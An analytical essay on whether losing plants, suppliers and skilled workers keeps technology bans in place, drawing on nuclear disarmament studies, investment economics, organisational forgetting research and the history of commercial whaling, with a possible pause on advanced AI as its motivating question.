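# Does losing industrial capacity and expertise make technology bans last, and could it happen with AI?

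## What does it mean for lost capacity to hold a ban in place?

When a government bans a technology, the factories that made it usually close. Owners scrap the machinery, suppliers find other customers, and the people who knew the work retire or change jobs. If the ban is later lifted, someone has to rebuild all of this before the technology can return. One theory is that some bans last for decades because rebuilding comes to cost more than anyone is willing to pay. The theory also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because a long halt to advanced systems would be easier to maintain if restarting grew harder every year.

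In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the London verification institute VERTIC, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) imagine a state that gives up all its nuclear weapons and decides a year later, perhaps under new leaders, to rebuild them. Bomb material comes from enrichment plants, which concentrate the explosive form of uranium, and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Even if the state had meant to close these plants, they would still be there, because a year is too short to dismantle them. Much of the material would also remain, so work on new weapons could start quickly. If the state had instead demolished the plants and destroyed most of the material years or even decades before it dismantled its last warhead, its leaders could be just as willing and free to order new weapons, but they would first have to rebuild the industry.

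### Capacity and the cost of going back

The two situations differ in whether the state has capacity, meaning the plants, equipment, suppliers and skilled people needed to make or use a technology. The reversal cost is the money and time needed to resume the technology after a stop. A ratchet moves easily one way and resists moving back. Lost capacity turns a ban into a ratchet if the reversal cost rises the longer the ban lasts.

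That rise is not automatic. If an owner mothballs a plant, shutting it but keeping it in repair, a restart is cheap. Even deliberate damage may delay a restart only briefly. Cliff and colleagues recount that the "disablement" of North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site was meant to delay a restart by only about a year. But engineers can also damage a plant so badly that building a new one would cost less than repairing it, which makes disabling it as effective as demolishing it.

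How much a single loss adds to the difficulty of reversing a ban also depends on what else survives. A state that has bomb material and expertise but no hall for assembling warheads can build one, whereas a state that has the hall but no bomb material faces a large industrial project. Closing enrichment plants achieves little while a large stock of enriched uranium remains. How hard a ban is to reverse therefore depends on whether the missing piece is slow or expensive to replace, not on how many factories have closed.

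Skilled people are among the slowest parts of a lost industry to replace. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and pass on to one another, and which documents do not fully capture. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whose work the VERTIC study draws on, give the example of the machinists who shape weapon components. The job takes practised skill even with computer-controlled tools, and if one generation of machinists died without training another, their successors would more or less have to reinvent the craft. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, put less weight on forgetting. They think institutions may be easy to dismantle but the underlying knowledge is virtually impossible to eliminate, because the science is old and a determined state could reconstitute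 it. I think the two views are mostly compatible in practice, because a country can keep the physics but lose the craft, and having to relearn the craft makes reversal harder.

Capacity also differs in whether it has other uses. Specialised capacity, such as a whaling factory ship, has little use outside the banned activity. Dual-use capacity stays in use during the ban because permitted activities need it. Enrichment plants, for example, make reactor fuel, and can make bomb material by running the same process for longer. A ban on nuclear weapons that leaves the fuel plants open may therefore last fifty years without making weapons production much harder to restart.

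### Capacity and intent

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, distinguishes a state's capacity to rearm from its intent to rearm. Capacity covers resources, materials, expertise and infrastructure. Intent is the political will to rearm, which depends on what nuclear weapons and disarmament mean to people in that society.

Countries combine the two in different ways. Cliff and colleagues argue that stockpiles and factories in the United States and Russia are so large that reversing past cuts depends only on political will. Libya had little industry and few experts, so building a bomb would have taken an enormous effort even if its leaders had wanted one. But limited capacity does not always stop a country. North Korea was also poor and went ahead anyway, at the expense of the rest of its economy.

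Lost capacity can help hold a ban in place only once the intent to use the technology has returned. While nobody wants it, the state of the factories makes no difference. If new leaders or a grave threat reversed opinion, the main remaining barriers would be technical and financial. But capacity and intent can also affect each other. For example, a minister who knows that rebuilding would take ten years may never propose it.

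### How reversible is reversible?

Cliff and colleagues treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, they ask how difficult or expensive a reversal would be, because no ban is irreversible in the dictionary sense that nobody can undo it. They describe five levels of irreversibility for a state that has disarmed, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What the state gives up | What it would need in order to rearm |
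|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assembled warheads, and production of new material for weapons | Reassembly, using the stored metal cores |
| 2 | The cores as well | New cores, made from remaining uranium or plutonium |
| 3 | All stocks of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium, with inspectors watching the remaining plants | New material, from inspected plants or hidden ones |
| 4 | All enrichment and reprocessing plants, civilian ones included | A new plant, and then new material |
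| 5 | Every nuclear facility, reactors included | A new nuclear industry |

An informed guess is that a hypothetical small state that started with ten bombs would need perhaps a decade or more to rearm from level five. The scale deliberately excludes missiles and warhead factories, but it still shows where the big steps are, such as the one between levels three and four, where the state loses its dual-use capacity and anyone trying to build a bomb has to start with construction.

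Ritchie extends the scale beyond level five, which covers the civil nuclear industry, to limits on major conventional weapons and then to a weakening of militarism in society as a whole. By that point the scale measures intent rather than capacity.

Few governments would accept the far end, and Ritchie does not suggest that they must. He draws on a 2018 paper by the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a body that studies how to check disarmament. The paper distinguishes "total" irreversibility, a permanent guarantee that no process can give, from "adequate" irreversibility, which means making reversal difficult enough. How difficult is a political judgement. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a comparison of six arms-control agreements, reports a different test from the same partnership, under which irreversibility is adequate when a country cannot go back on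 its commitment without observers finding out. This test concerns detection rather than difficulty. Cliff and colleagues stress that inspectors can detect rearmament and perhaps deter it but cannot themselves prevent it. Detection and difficulty still reinforce each other, because if rebuilding takes eight years, those who detect it have time to act.

There is a case against making a ban as hard to reverse as possible. Jonathan Schell argued that a surviving ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would keep a disarmed world stable, because any state tempted to cheat would expect others to follow quickly. States may also refuse to disarm at all if they can never go back. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* objects that disarmers treat irreversibility as almost totemic, and answers Isaiah's swords beaten into ploughshares with Joel's ploughshares beaten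 into swords. The evidence in *The Irreversibility Paradox* also supports this case, since the more flexible agreements in its sample were more resilient. The sample is only six very different agreements, which is weak support for a general rule, and the study calls its case comparison a "first cut", but the finding is a reason to doubt that the hardest ban to reverse always lasts longest.

### Weak and strong decline

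The nuclear scale lists things a state can demolish, so it is less useful for explaining how a technology declines when nobody is demolishing it. Koretsky (2023), a chapter on how technologies decline, is a better guide to this. Koretsky treats a working technology as three elements that routine use keeps connected: materials, such as tools and production plants; competencies, meaning the knowledge of how to design, make and use the technology; and meanings, which include laws and public attitudes. Ritchie adds institutions, the organisations and established practices that maintain the other three.

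In weak decline, people have stopped making or using the technology, but its elements survive, so somebody can put them back together. In strong decline, the elements have broken up too. The tools are scrap, the experts have died or moved to other trades, and the technology must largely be rebuilt.

Two of Koretsky's cases show the difference. Cloud seeding, the practice of scattering particles into clouds to bring on rain, lost most of its US federal money in the 1970s, after the press revealed its use in the Vietnam War and a 1977 treaty outlawed military weather modification. Small private and state projects continued to help farmers and fight forest fires, and much of the skill survived in them and in meteorology. When interest in engineering the climate grew in the 1990s, people could build on that skill, and by 2010 the seeded area in the United States was at least twice that of the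 earlier peak years. By contrast, the team behind the Ural, a popular Soviet computer of the 1960s, broke up. The ministry moved resources to a rival series, the ES EVM, and the lead designer left, followed by junior engineers. The rest of the team gradually left or retired, and one intact machine survives in a museum.

Koretsky calls strong decline "more of a hypothetical category" because hardly anyone can establish that every competent person and every usable part has gone. Judgements differ even on well-documented cases. Koretsky lists nuclear weapon testing under weak decline, while Ritchie sees the American test programme moving towards strong decline. So it is safer to treat weak and strong decline as ends of a range, and to ask which elements of a given technology are missing.

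### Four ways for a technology to stop

How an activity is stopped affects how quickly the capacity for it is lost. A legal ban forbids an activity outright, but often covers only part of it. The 1977 treaty, for example, covered military weather modification but not civilian cloud seeding, with the result just described. A phase-out cuts production or use in steps until it ends, as the European Union did with incandescent light bulbs. The steps give firms time to prepare, and also put factory closures and workers' departures on a timetable.

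A moratorium is a suspension presented as temporary, whether or not it ends. By 2011, four of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had declared moratoria on making new material for weapons, while talks on a permanent treaty had achieved almost nothing. Owners who expect a suspension to end have a reason to maintain their plants and keep their staff, so capacity may decay more slowly under a moratorium than under a permanent ban with the same rules.

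In a commercial collapse there is no rule to repeal. Film cameras mostly disappeared because buyers preferred digital ones. Such cases are useful for comparison because they show what happens to plants and skills when market forces alone cause the decline. However, the line between commercial collapse and deliberate policy is blurry. Koretsky points out that the decline of British coal looks like the result of policy if a historian starts with the government's pit closures, but that the industry was already losing its competitiveness in 1925.

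### Three tests

To say that lost capacity holds a ban in place is to make three claims, and each can be true without the next.

- **Decay:** did capacity in fact run down while the technology was out of use?
- **Cost:** did the decay raise the reversal cost, or could a returning industry have bought, borrowed or converted what it needed?
- **Decision:** did that cost change what somebody decided, so that a government or company that wanted to go back gave up, waited or settled for less?

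Cloud seeding fails on decay, because too much of its capacity survived. The Ural passes on decay and very probably on cost, because its engineers had gone and their written records had become hard to follow. It fails on decision, because its users had moved to the ES EVM and nobody wanted the Ural back, so lost capacity wasn't needed to keep it away. Koretsky notes that the Ural and the light bulb both had substitutes, while cloud seeding, the technology that returned, had none. With three cases, substitution explains the pattern at least as well as lost skill does.

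It is usually hard to tell whether lost capacity is holding a ban in place, because low demand, stigma, organised supporters of the ban and inspection can each do so with every factory intact. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas surveys technologies that states and companies delayed or dropped, and finds causes as various as cost, treaty commitments, bureaucratic infighting and fear of the risks. Maas also warns that later observers tend to assume an abandoned technology was never viable and that its makers knew it. It is similarly easy to overstate the role of lost capacity, because ruined factories are visible and the reasons for a decision often are not.

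The best evidence that lost capacity affected a decision is therefore a record from the time showing that an official or a firm wanted to resume, worked out the cost, and decided against it for that reason. Such records will miss some real cases, such as a minister who never proposed resuming because the capacity was gone. But without one, we can't rule out that the ban lasted for reasons unrelated to the factory's closure.

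## Why does going back cost more as time passes?

Resuming a banned activity usually costs more than never having stopped. Part of the extra cost arises as soon as the owner scraps the plant, even if nobody forgets how to run it. The rest builds up over the years as skilled people leave and suppliers close. Only this growing part can make a ban harder to reverse over time, but the immediate part can be enough to keep an industry from returning.

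### Why a firm that has left stays out

Economists call a cost sunk when whoever paid it cannot get the money back, as with the cost of building a specialised factory that nobody else would buy. Suppose a plant makes one unit of a product a year. Running it costs 1 a year and building it costs 4, all of it sunk. At an interest rate of 2.5%, interest on the 4 adds 0.1 a year. If the product's price never changed, a newcomer would build a plant at any price above 1.1, while the owner of an existing plant would keep running it at any price above 1. At a price of 1.05, existing plants would keep running but nobody would build new ones.

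That gap is small, but it widens a lot when future prices are uncertain. The economist Avinash Dixit explained why in a 1989 article, *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*. A newcomer who builds when the price is 1.1 may see it fall below 1 the following year, so it makes sense to wait for a price high enough to leave some room for a fall. It also makes sense for an owner who is losing money to put up with losses for a while, because if the owner scraps the plant and the price recovers, getting back in will cost another 4. Using the numbers above, suppose the price moves randomly with no trend and a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes) of 10%. In Dixit's model, the firm should then enter only when the price rises to about 1.47 and leave only when it falls to about 0.77.

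Economists call it hysteresis when the state of an industry depends on its history as well as on present conditions. At a price of 1.2, existing firms stay in business but outside firms don't enter, although both face the same market and could use the same technology.

A ban pushes out firms that would have stayed. If the government lifts the ban ten years later and the price is still 1.2, a firm that scrapped its plant won't come back, even though it would never have left by choice. This effect occurs even if no skill is lost, and it doesn't grow with time, since the firm would make the same decision a month after scrapping the plant.

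Firms do seem to behave this way. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms wait to invest until the price is well above their long-run average cost, and that they stay in business for long periods while making losses. The theory was an attempt to explain these habits, so they are not an independent test of it, but they do show that the gap between the prices at which firms enter and leave exists in practice.

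### How much a project must be worth

A simpler model, which the economists Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel published in 1986, gives a formula for how far above its cost a project's value must rise before a firm should invest:

V* = I × β / (β − 1)

Here V* is the threshold, the lowest project value at which the firm should go ahead, and I is the sunk cost of the investment. The number β is always greater than 1 and summarises how much the firm gains by waiting. It is the positive solution of

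½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

where σ is the volatility of the project's value, r is the discount rate, and δ is the payout rate, meaning the yearly income, as a share of the project's value, that the firm gives up while it waits.

The textbook case sets r and δ at 4% and σ at 20%. The middle term is then zero, and the equation reduces to β(β − 1) = 2, so β = 2 and V* = 2I. The project must therefore be worth at least twice what it costs before the firm invests. At one and a half times its cost, it would be profitable on average, but the firm still does better to wait and see whether the value falls.

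The multiple depends heavily on volatility, dropping to about 1.4 when σ is 10% and rising to about 3.7 when σ is 40%. Investors in a previously banned industry would also have to allow for a second ban, which could suddenly wipe out the value of a new plant. That risk lowers what the project is worth to them, making the threshold harder to reach.

The formula applies only when the cost I is fixed. If the firm expects the cost to rise, it should invest sooner, because waiting becomes more expensive. With the textbook numbers and a cost that rises by 3% a year, the firm should invest once the project is worth about 1.6 times its cost at that time. If the cost falls by 3% a year, the multiple rises to about 2.6, because the firm can get a cheaper plant by waiting.

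This complicates the idea that a rising reversal cost protects a ban, because anyone who hopes to resume has a reason to do so early, before the experts retire. A ban may therefore face the most pressure in the years just after closure, and the rising cost helps only if the ban survives them. However, the formula describes a firm that maximises its own value. Ministers weighing repeal may care more about jobs or national security, so the formula is only a rough guide to what they would do.

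### How fast organisations forget

Whether the reversal cost rises depends partly on how quickly an industry loses its skill. Economists have studied this through the learning curve, the tendency of a factory to get better at a job the more it does it. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant that had just adopted a new model and a new way of working. The average car had about 70 defects at the start and about 20 eight weeks later. Each tenfold increase in the total number of cars the plant had made roughly halved the defect rate.

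To measure forgetting, researchers model experience as a stock that grows with production and shrinks by a fixed share each month. If a factory slows down and then needs more hours per unit than they would predict from its past output, they infer that experience was lost and estimate the monthly rate.

The best-known estimates of how fast experience is lost come from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced to a standard design during the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) compared yards' productivity with their past output and found that yards lost experience very quickly. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog essay, quotes a summary by César Hidalgo, who studies how knowledge grows in economies, that puts the loss at 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would have had between 3% and 14% of its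 experience left after a year. Argote and colleagues also found that yards which started later were more productive from the start, so newcomers were picking up some of what others had learned.

C. Lanier Benkard (2000) used the same approach on the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed's output rose and fell with its orders, so Benkard could see how the labour needed per aircraft changed after years of low output. He estimated that the firm lost 39% of its experience each year.

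Later researchers have disputed both results. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the shipyard data from primary records in the US National Archives, which made it possible to account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to a more difficult ship needs more hours, which looks like forgetting in cruder data. Thompson's rates of forgetting were far lower than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3% to 6% a month, which would still halve a yard's experience in one to two years, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

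The aircraft result has faced a similar challenge. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked as economists at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. They examined costs before and after strikes at McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. They also built a model of production that included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft, which matter because airlines may ask the manufacturer to take parts out of unfinished planes. The model tracked McDonnell Douglas's costs closely without assuming any organisational forgetting. For Lockheed, forgetting played a much smaller role in the model than in earlier work.

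The strikes are weak evidence about bans, though, because they were short and supervisors and managers took the strikers' places on the line. This meant that the people who understood the whole process kept practising it.

Levitt and colleagues also had difficulty distinguishing forgetting from other causes. Their model implies that the car plant lost 3% to 7% of its experience every week, which would leave 3% to 20% of that experience after a 45-week production year with no new output. Yet adding forgetting to the model barely improved its fit to the data, so a model can estimate a very high rate of loss even when the data provide little evidence of forgetting.

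### Where the skill is

For bans, where the skill resides may matter more than how quickly a working factory loses it. Seven weeks after production began at the car plant, a second shift started with entirely new workers, who had spent one week watching the first shift. Their defect rate was slightly below the first shift's from the beginning. If the skill had been mainly in the first workers, the newcomers should have made the same early mistakes. Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the knowledge gained at the plant was in its equipment and organisation, and they found that absent workers made little difference to quality.

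This is reassuring for a factory that loses some of its staff but worrying for an industry under a ban, because a ban breaks up the organisation and often leads to the equipment being scrapped as well. Newcomers would have no experienced first shift to watch.

David and Brachet's *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* found that ambulance companies lost experience both when staff left and when those who stayed got rusty, with departures accounting for twice as much of the forgetting. Eric Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) estimated that less than half of the experience pizza franchises had at the start of a month remained at the end. In manufacturing, *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* studied 2,732 quality-improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a carmaker and found that forgetting affected the gains in quality.

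Skill can also be specific to a product. When the car plant introduced a second version of its model, defects on the new version started high and took about four weeks to fall to the level of the first. Defects on a third version did not fall that far within the production year. An industry that restarts after twenty years will probably build a newer design, so even well-preserved experience with the old one would be less useful than it seems.

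All these studies observed organisations that were still operating, so none measured what happens when an industry closes. The yearly rate of forgetting remains unsettled, and a figure such as 39% can't be assumed to apply to a ban. But the main objections concern whether firms forget during slowdowns and strikes. They give little reason to think that an industry keeps its skill after its plant is gone and its workforce has scattered.

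Costs also rise much only after a large loss of experience. If labour costs followed the car plant's curve for defects, a firm that lost 39% of its experience in a year would see them rise by only about 16%. Ten years of losses at that rate would leave less than 1% of the experience and make labour about 4.4 times as expensive. That estimate extrapolates the curve a long way, and the increase should have a ceiling, because a returning firm can hardly do much worse than the first firm that ever attempted the job.

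### Decay against progress elsewhere

While a banned industry decays, the rest of the economy keeps improving. Machine tools get better, software gets cheaper, and engineers in neighbouring fields solve problems that the old industry had to solve for itself. A simple model shows how the two forces compete. Its numbers are invented, and describe no real industry:

I(t) = [1 + 9(1 − e^(−0.1t))] × e^(−gt)

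I(t) is the reversal cost t years after the stop, as a multiple of the cost on the first day. The term in square brackets represents decay. It rises from 1 towards a ceiling of 10, slowing as less remains to be lost. The last term represents outside progress, which makes rebuilding cheaper at a rate of g a year.

| Years since the stop | No outside progress (g = 0) | Slow progress (g = 3%) | Fast progress (g = 30%) |
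|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |

With no outside progress, going back costs almost seven times as much after ten years as it did on the first day. A firm that requires a project to be worth twice its cost would then need one worth more than 13 times the first-day cost, compared with twice that cost at the start. With slow progress, going back after ten years costs about five times as much as on the first day. With fast progress, the cost peaks at about 1.4 times its starting level after two years, returns to that level after five, and falls to a third of it by the tenth year.

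The cost of going back rises only while decay adds more to it each year than outside progress removes. In this model the cost always starts falling eventually, because progress continues while there is less and less left to decay. After ten years decay adds only about 5% a year, and after twenty less than 2%. Even with progress of 3% a year, the cost therefore stops rising after about fourteen years. But it would take more than seventy years to fall back to 1, longer than most political movements for repeal could be expected to last.

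In a real case, g is difficult to estimate because outside progress counts only if the banned industry could use it. Better computers do little for a reactor builder who lacks qualified welders. Usable progress comes mainly through dual-use capacity, since permitted industries keep improving the same tools and training the same kinds of people. A technology can also lose capacity quickly and still benefit from outside progress. AI chips age quickly, for instance, but if other uses keep the chip factories busy, their replacements may be better and cheaper. In other cases g may hardly matter. The cost of restarting a recently closed reactor in Germany, for example, depends mostly on how far the owner has dismantled it.

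### The lobby for repeal shrinks too

Lost capacity can also weaken political opposition to a ban. A working industry has profits to spend on lobbying, employees who vote, and towns that depend on it. As plants close, the profits stop, and the workers find other jobs or retire. Fewer people then stand to gain from repeal, and those who do have less money to lobby for it. Meanwhile, the makers of substitutes may have grown large enough to defend the ban.

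This could hold a ban in place even if rebuilding were cheap. In terms of the three tests, capacity would have decayed and the decay would have affected the decision, but the cost of reversal would have played no part. The record would also show that hardly anyone had asked the minister to resume, rather than that the minister had considered it and been put off by the price.

Support for this mechanism is mostly theoretical and comes from research on trade protection. James Cassing and Arye Hillman (1986), in *Shifting Comparative Advantage and Senescent Industry Collapse*, modelled an industry that relies on tariffs and slowly loses business to imports. As the industry shrinks, it loses political influence, until it can no longer keep the tariff and contracts abruptly. A ban could have a similar effect, shrinking an industry until it has too little influence to win repeal.

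But declining industries are often good at getting government support. In *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, Richard Baldwin and Frédéric Robert-Nicoud (2007) argue that firms in these industries lobby harder because they can keep the benefit. The sunk cost of entry keeps out newcomers, who would otherwise compete the benefit away, as they do in a growing industry.

The two arguments are compatible if they apply at different stages. Owners of an idle plant would gain a lot from repeal and share the gains with few others, so they should lobby hard for it. Once they have scrapped the plant, they are in the same position as any other potential entrant. This again makes a ban most vulnerable in its early years, and it suggests that scrapping plants weakens the opposition more than closing them does. Neither model is about bans, though, so stronger support would have to come from records of who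 was still asking for repeal, and with what resources, as a banned industry shrank.

The mechanism should be weakest where the firms survive by selling something else. A chemical company that has lost one product to a ban still has its lobbyists and its access to ministers, but after enough years without that product, it may no longer have any reason to use them to get the ban lifted.

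## Did scrapping the fleets keep commercial whaling from returning?

Commercial whaling is weaker evidence than it appears that lost capacity keeps a ban in place. In the early 1960s, five countries sent 21 factory ships to the Antarctic every summer. Only one such ship now works anywhere in the world, and the international ban on commercial whaling has lasted forty years. But most of the ships had stopped sailing long before the ban, largely because whales had become scarce, and three countries that wanted to resume whaling have done so.

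### What a whaling fleet was

Pelagic whaling is whaling on the open sea, away from any shore station. By the early 1960s a typical expedition had one factory ship and about twelve catchers, the small, fast boats that chased and harpooned the whales. In Whalers' Memory Bank's *The factory ship*, the engineer George Whitfield describes how one worked. A winch hauled each dead whale up a ramp in the stern. On deck, flensers cut up the carcass with long knives and fed the pieces into kettles about a metre across. Steam drew out the oil, and the dried residue became fertiliser. The oil went largely to makers of margarine and soap, who could also use vegetable oils.

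Most of this had no other use. Cargo lines didn't need the kettles, and few employers outside whaling would pay for a flenser's skill. The hull was more adaptable. Japan's main factory ship for three decades, the Nisshin Maru, was a converted cargo vessel, according to Ryall's *Japan starts sea trials of whaling mother ship Kangei Maru*. Some knowledge also carried over to other trades. *After Withdrawal from the IWC* (Holm, 2019), a study of Japan's coastal whaling towns, describes a former whaler who did well in whale watching because he was so good at spotting whales. The specialised capacity was therefore mainly the processing plant and the crews who knew how to run it.

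### The fleets shrank before the ban

The table shows how many factory ships and catchers worked in the Antarctic. Seasons ran through the southern summer, from one calendar year into the next. The pre-war figures come from *Antarctic Whaling* (1935), a note in the journal *Polar Record*, and from the Nordic journal *Le Nord* (1938). The later figures come from official yearbooks: the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LIV* (1965) and *International Whaling Statistics LXIV* (1969), and a volume from the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics (1983).

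| Season | Factory ships | Catchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1934/35 | more than 20 | about 140 |
| 1937/38 | 31 | – |
| 1945/46 | 9 | 77 |
| 1950/51 | 19 | 239 |
| 1961/62 | 21 | 261 |
| 1968/69 | 6 | 84 |
| 1972/73 | 7 | 82 |
| 1978/79 | 3 | 30 |
| 1981/82 | 2 | 12 |

The fleet shrank twice and recovered quickly the first time. Only nine factory ships sailed in the first season after the Second World War, but 15 sailed a year later and 19 in 1950/51. Companies could replace the ships within a few years when there were whales to catch and customers for the oil. But the break had been short and many of the crews were still available, so the recovery is weak evidence about whether whaling could restart after a generation.

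The second decline was permanent, but some of the capacity that other countries gave up passed to Japan, which still wanted it. Britain left Antarctic whaling after the 1962/63 season, the Netherlands after 1963/64, and Norway withdrew its last factory ship after 1967/68. Under a 1962 agreement, the five countries whaling in the Antarctic divided the permitted catch among themselves, and a country that sold a factory ship could transfer quota with it. Japan bought two British ships and one Norwegian ship on these terms. It did not use one of the British ships in the Antarctic in the season after the sale, which suggests that it wanted the quota at least as much as the ship. Japanese companies also ran two shore stations on the island of South Georgia in 1963/64, though nobody had whaled from the island the season before.

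Norway's remaining ships dropped out over the next few seasons. The last, the Kosmos IV, did not take part in the 1968/69 season, although Norway still had the right to take almost a quarter of the catch.

Whaling nations founded the International Whaling Commission (IWC) in 1946 to manage whale stocks, but it did not vote for a moratorium until 1982. The moratorium set commercial catch limits at zero from 1986, with a review planned for 1990. By the time of the vote, the Antarctic fleet had already shrunk from 21 factory ships to two, with most of the decline before 1970.

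An earlier rule does account for part of the later decline. In 1979 the IWC barred factory ships from taking any whales except minkes, a small species that the big fleets had long ignored. (The US Marine Mammal Commission reprints the text in its compendium of treaties.) By the following season, the number of factory ships working worldwide had fallen from seven to three, and the number of catchers from 92 to 36. So a partial ban had already removed much of the remaining fleet before the 1982 moratorium.

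### Why the ships left, and whether that helped the ban pass

Whaling companies left the Antarctic because hunting there no longer paid. In the 1950s, a catcher boat averaged 103 to 126 barrels of whale oil per day of work. By the late 1960s it averaged 33, the lowest figure on record, even though the average catcher's engine had become about a third more powerful over the decade. In 1963/64 Norway caught only 53% of its quota and the Netherlands 57%, so the legal limit can't have held those two fleets back.

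Schneider and Pearce (2005) conclude in *Did regulation save the whales?* that economics, rather than the moratorium, saved the whales. The catch figures support this for the 1960s, when companies stopped whaling with quota left. Their conclusion fits the end of the 1970s less well, because the Soviet Union and Japan were still sending factory ships to hunt sperm whales until the 1979 rule stopped them. The worldwide sperm whale catch then fell from about 8,500 to 2,100 in one year.

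Scarce whales and cheaper oils could therefore explain both the loss of the fleets and the ban. The scarcity made whaling unprofitable and convinced environmental groups and many governments that it had to stop. If so, the loss of the fleets would have coincided with the ban even if scrapped ships could have been replaced at no cost.

The loss of the fleets may still have made the ban easier to adopt. Holm describes the IWC of 1982 as mainly former whaling nations and new members that had never hunted whales. Britain and the Netherlands no longer had Antarctic whaling companies to oppose a ban, while Japan and Norway, which still had working whalers, filed formal objections. That fits the idea that a shrinking industry loses political influence, although this industry had shrunk mostly because whales had become scarce and only partly because of a ban.

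It is hard to say how much the lost fleets affected the vote. The new members had no whaling industry to lose and might have supplied enough votes anyway, and the campaign against whaling was powerful in its own right. I think Britain would probably have found the moratorium harder to support if it had still had two factory ships at sea, but that is a guess.

### Norway and Iceland went back with small boats

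A ban can pass because an industry has disappeared, but last for some other reason. The countries that returned to whaling are better evidence of what keeps the ban in place, because they wanted to resume.

The moratorium never bound Norway, which had objected to it, but Norway still suspended its commercial hunt after the 1987 season and resumed it in 1993. By then it had been without an Antarctic factory ship for 25 years, but it didn't need one because its whalers hunted minke whales close to home from small boats that also fished. They caught 1,963 minke whales in 1982. The boats and crews had other work during the suspension, so resuming the hunt mostly meant refitting the boats for whaling. Norway has not gone back to the Antarctic. Hysteresis from scrapping ships could explain that, but so could weak demand, and Norway had left the Antarctic while it still had a ship to send.

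Iceland also had a small shore-based industry, with one whaling station and four catchers operating in every season from 1973 to 1982, according to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics. In November 1986 two activists broke into a whaling station there and smashed computers and equipment with sledgehammers, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iceland Seizes Paul Watson Foundation’s Boat as it Tracks Whale Hunt*. The industry survived both the damage and the long stop that followed. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006, and its one surviving whaling company, Hvalur, used catchers from before the moratorium.

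Hvalur now has two catchers and about 150 staff during its June-to-September season (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2026, *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban*). By mid-September 2026 it had caught 85 fin whales out of a quota of 150. The authorities had also allowed a catch of 168 minke whales for the year (Williams, 2026, *Iceland towards ban on whaling*). An interim government had issued whaling licences in December 2024 that run until 2029.

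Iceland's present government has a majority in parliament and plans to submit a bill for a permanent whaling ban in February 2027, as Reuters' *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026) reports. Hvalur's head, Kristján Loftsson, expects the company to survive because earlier bills failed. In a recent poll, 41% of Icelanders opposed whaling, a third supported it and the rest were neutral. Iceland is plainly still able to hunt whales, so its capacity is not at issue in this debate.

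### Japan kept a fleet at work

Japan had the most to lose from the moratorium and did the most to keep its whaling capacity. It withdrew its objection in 1985 under American pressure and stopped commercial whaling at the end of 1987. But the whaling convention allows countries to kill whales for research, and Japan switched its Antarctic fleet to a research programme. A new company, Kyodo Senpaku, ran the expeditions with about 200 employees, three catchers and a factory ship, and the meat went on sale in Japan. The official purpose was to collect data on whale stocks. Holm adds that Japan also wanted to preserve what was left of the industry so it could resume commercial whaling as soon as the IWC lifted the moratorium.

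Part of the industry did disappear. Before the moratorium, Japan also had a fleet of larger coastal boats, which hunted big whales in its own waters. The government closed this branch in 1987, after overhunting and weak demand had undermined it, and compensated the large fishing companies that owned it. The smaller coastal whalers lost the right to hunt minke whales, their main catch, but survived by hunting small numbers of Baird's beaked whales and pilot whales, which the moratorium did not cover. From 2002, the research programme hired them to catch minkes as well. The research catch provided about 40% of the income of one company in the town of Ayukawa.

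This kept the small boats in business but brought in few new people. By the end of 2018 only about 40 coastal whalers remained, and many were past retirement age. Two companies in the northern town of Abashiri had spent years without their own crews or boats and depended on whalers from other towns. A former whaler there told Holm that he couldn't see how whaling could resume without equipment, boats or young people willing to do the work.

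Commercial whaling returned even though fleets had been scrapped. Japan left the IWC on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling the next day (Kobashiri, 2022, *Whaling industry struggling after 3 years of commercial whaling*). The thirty-year ban did not delay the restart, because the ships and crews only had to change the rules they worked under. Kyodo Senpaku's factory ship moved from the Antarctic to Japanese waters, where it now hunts large whales offshore, much as the lost coastal fleet used to.

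Japan's long wait to leave the International Whaling Commission had little to do with capacity. Holm asked the head of a coastal whaling company why the government had taken thirty years to leave. He replied that Japan could always have left, but cared about its public image and its commitment to international rules. He added that Japan had recently seen the United States and some European countries leave international bodies that didn't suit them. A scientist in the research programme thought the government gave up the Antarctic hunt to limit the damage to Japan's reputation. Holm also notes that the Antarctic expeditions had received large public subsidies.

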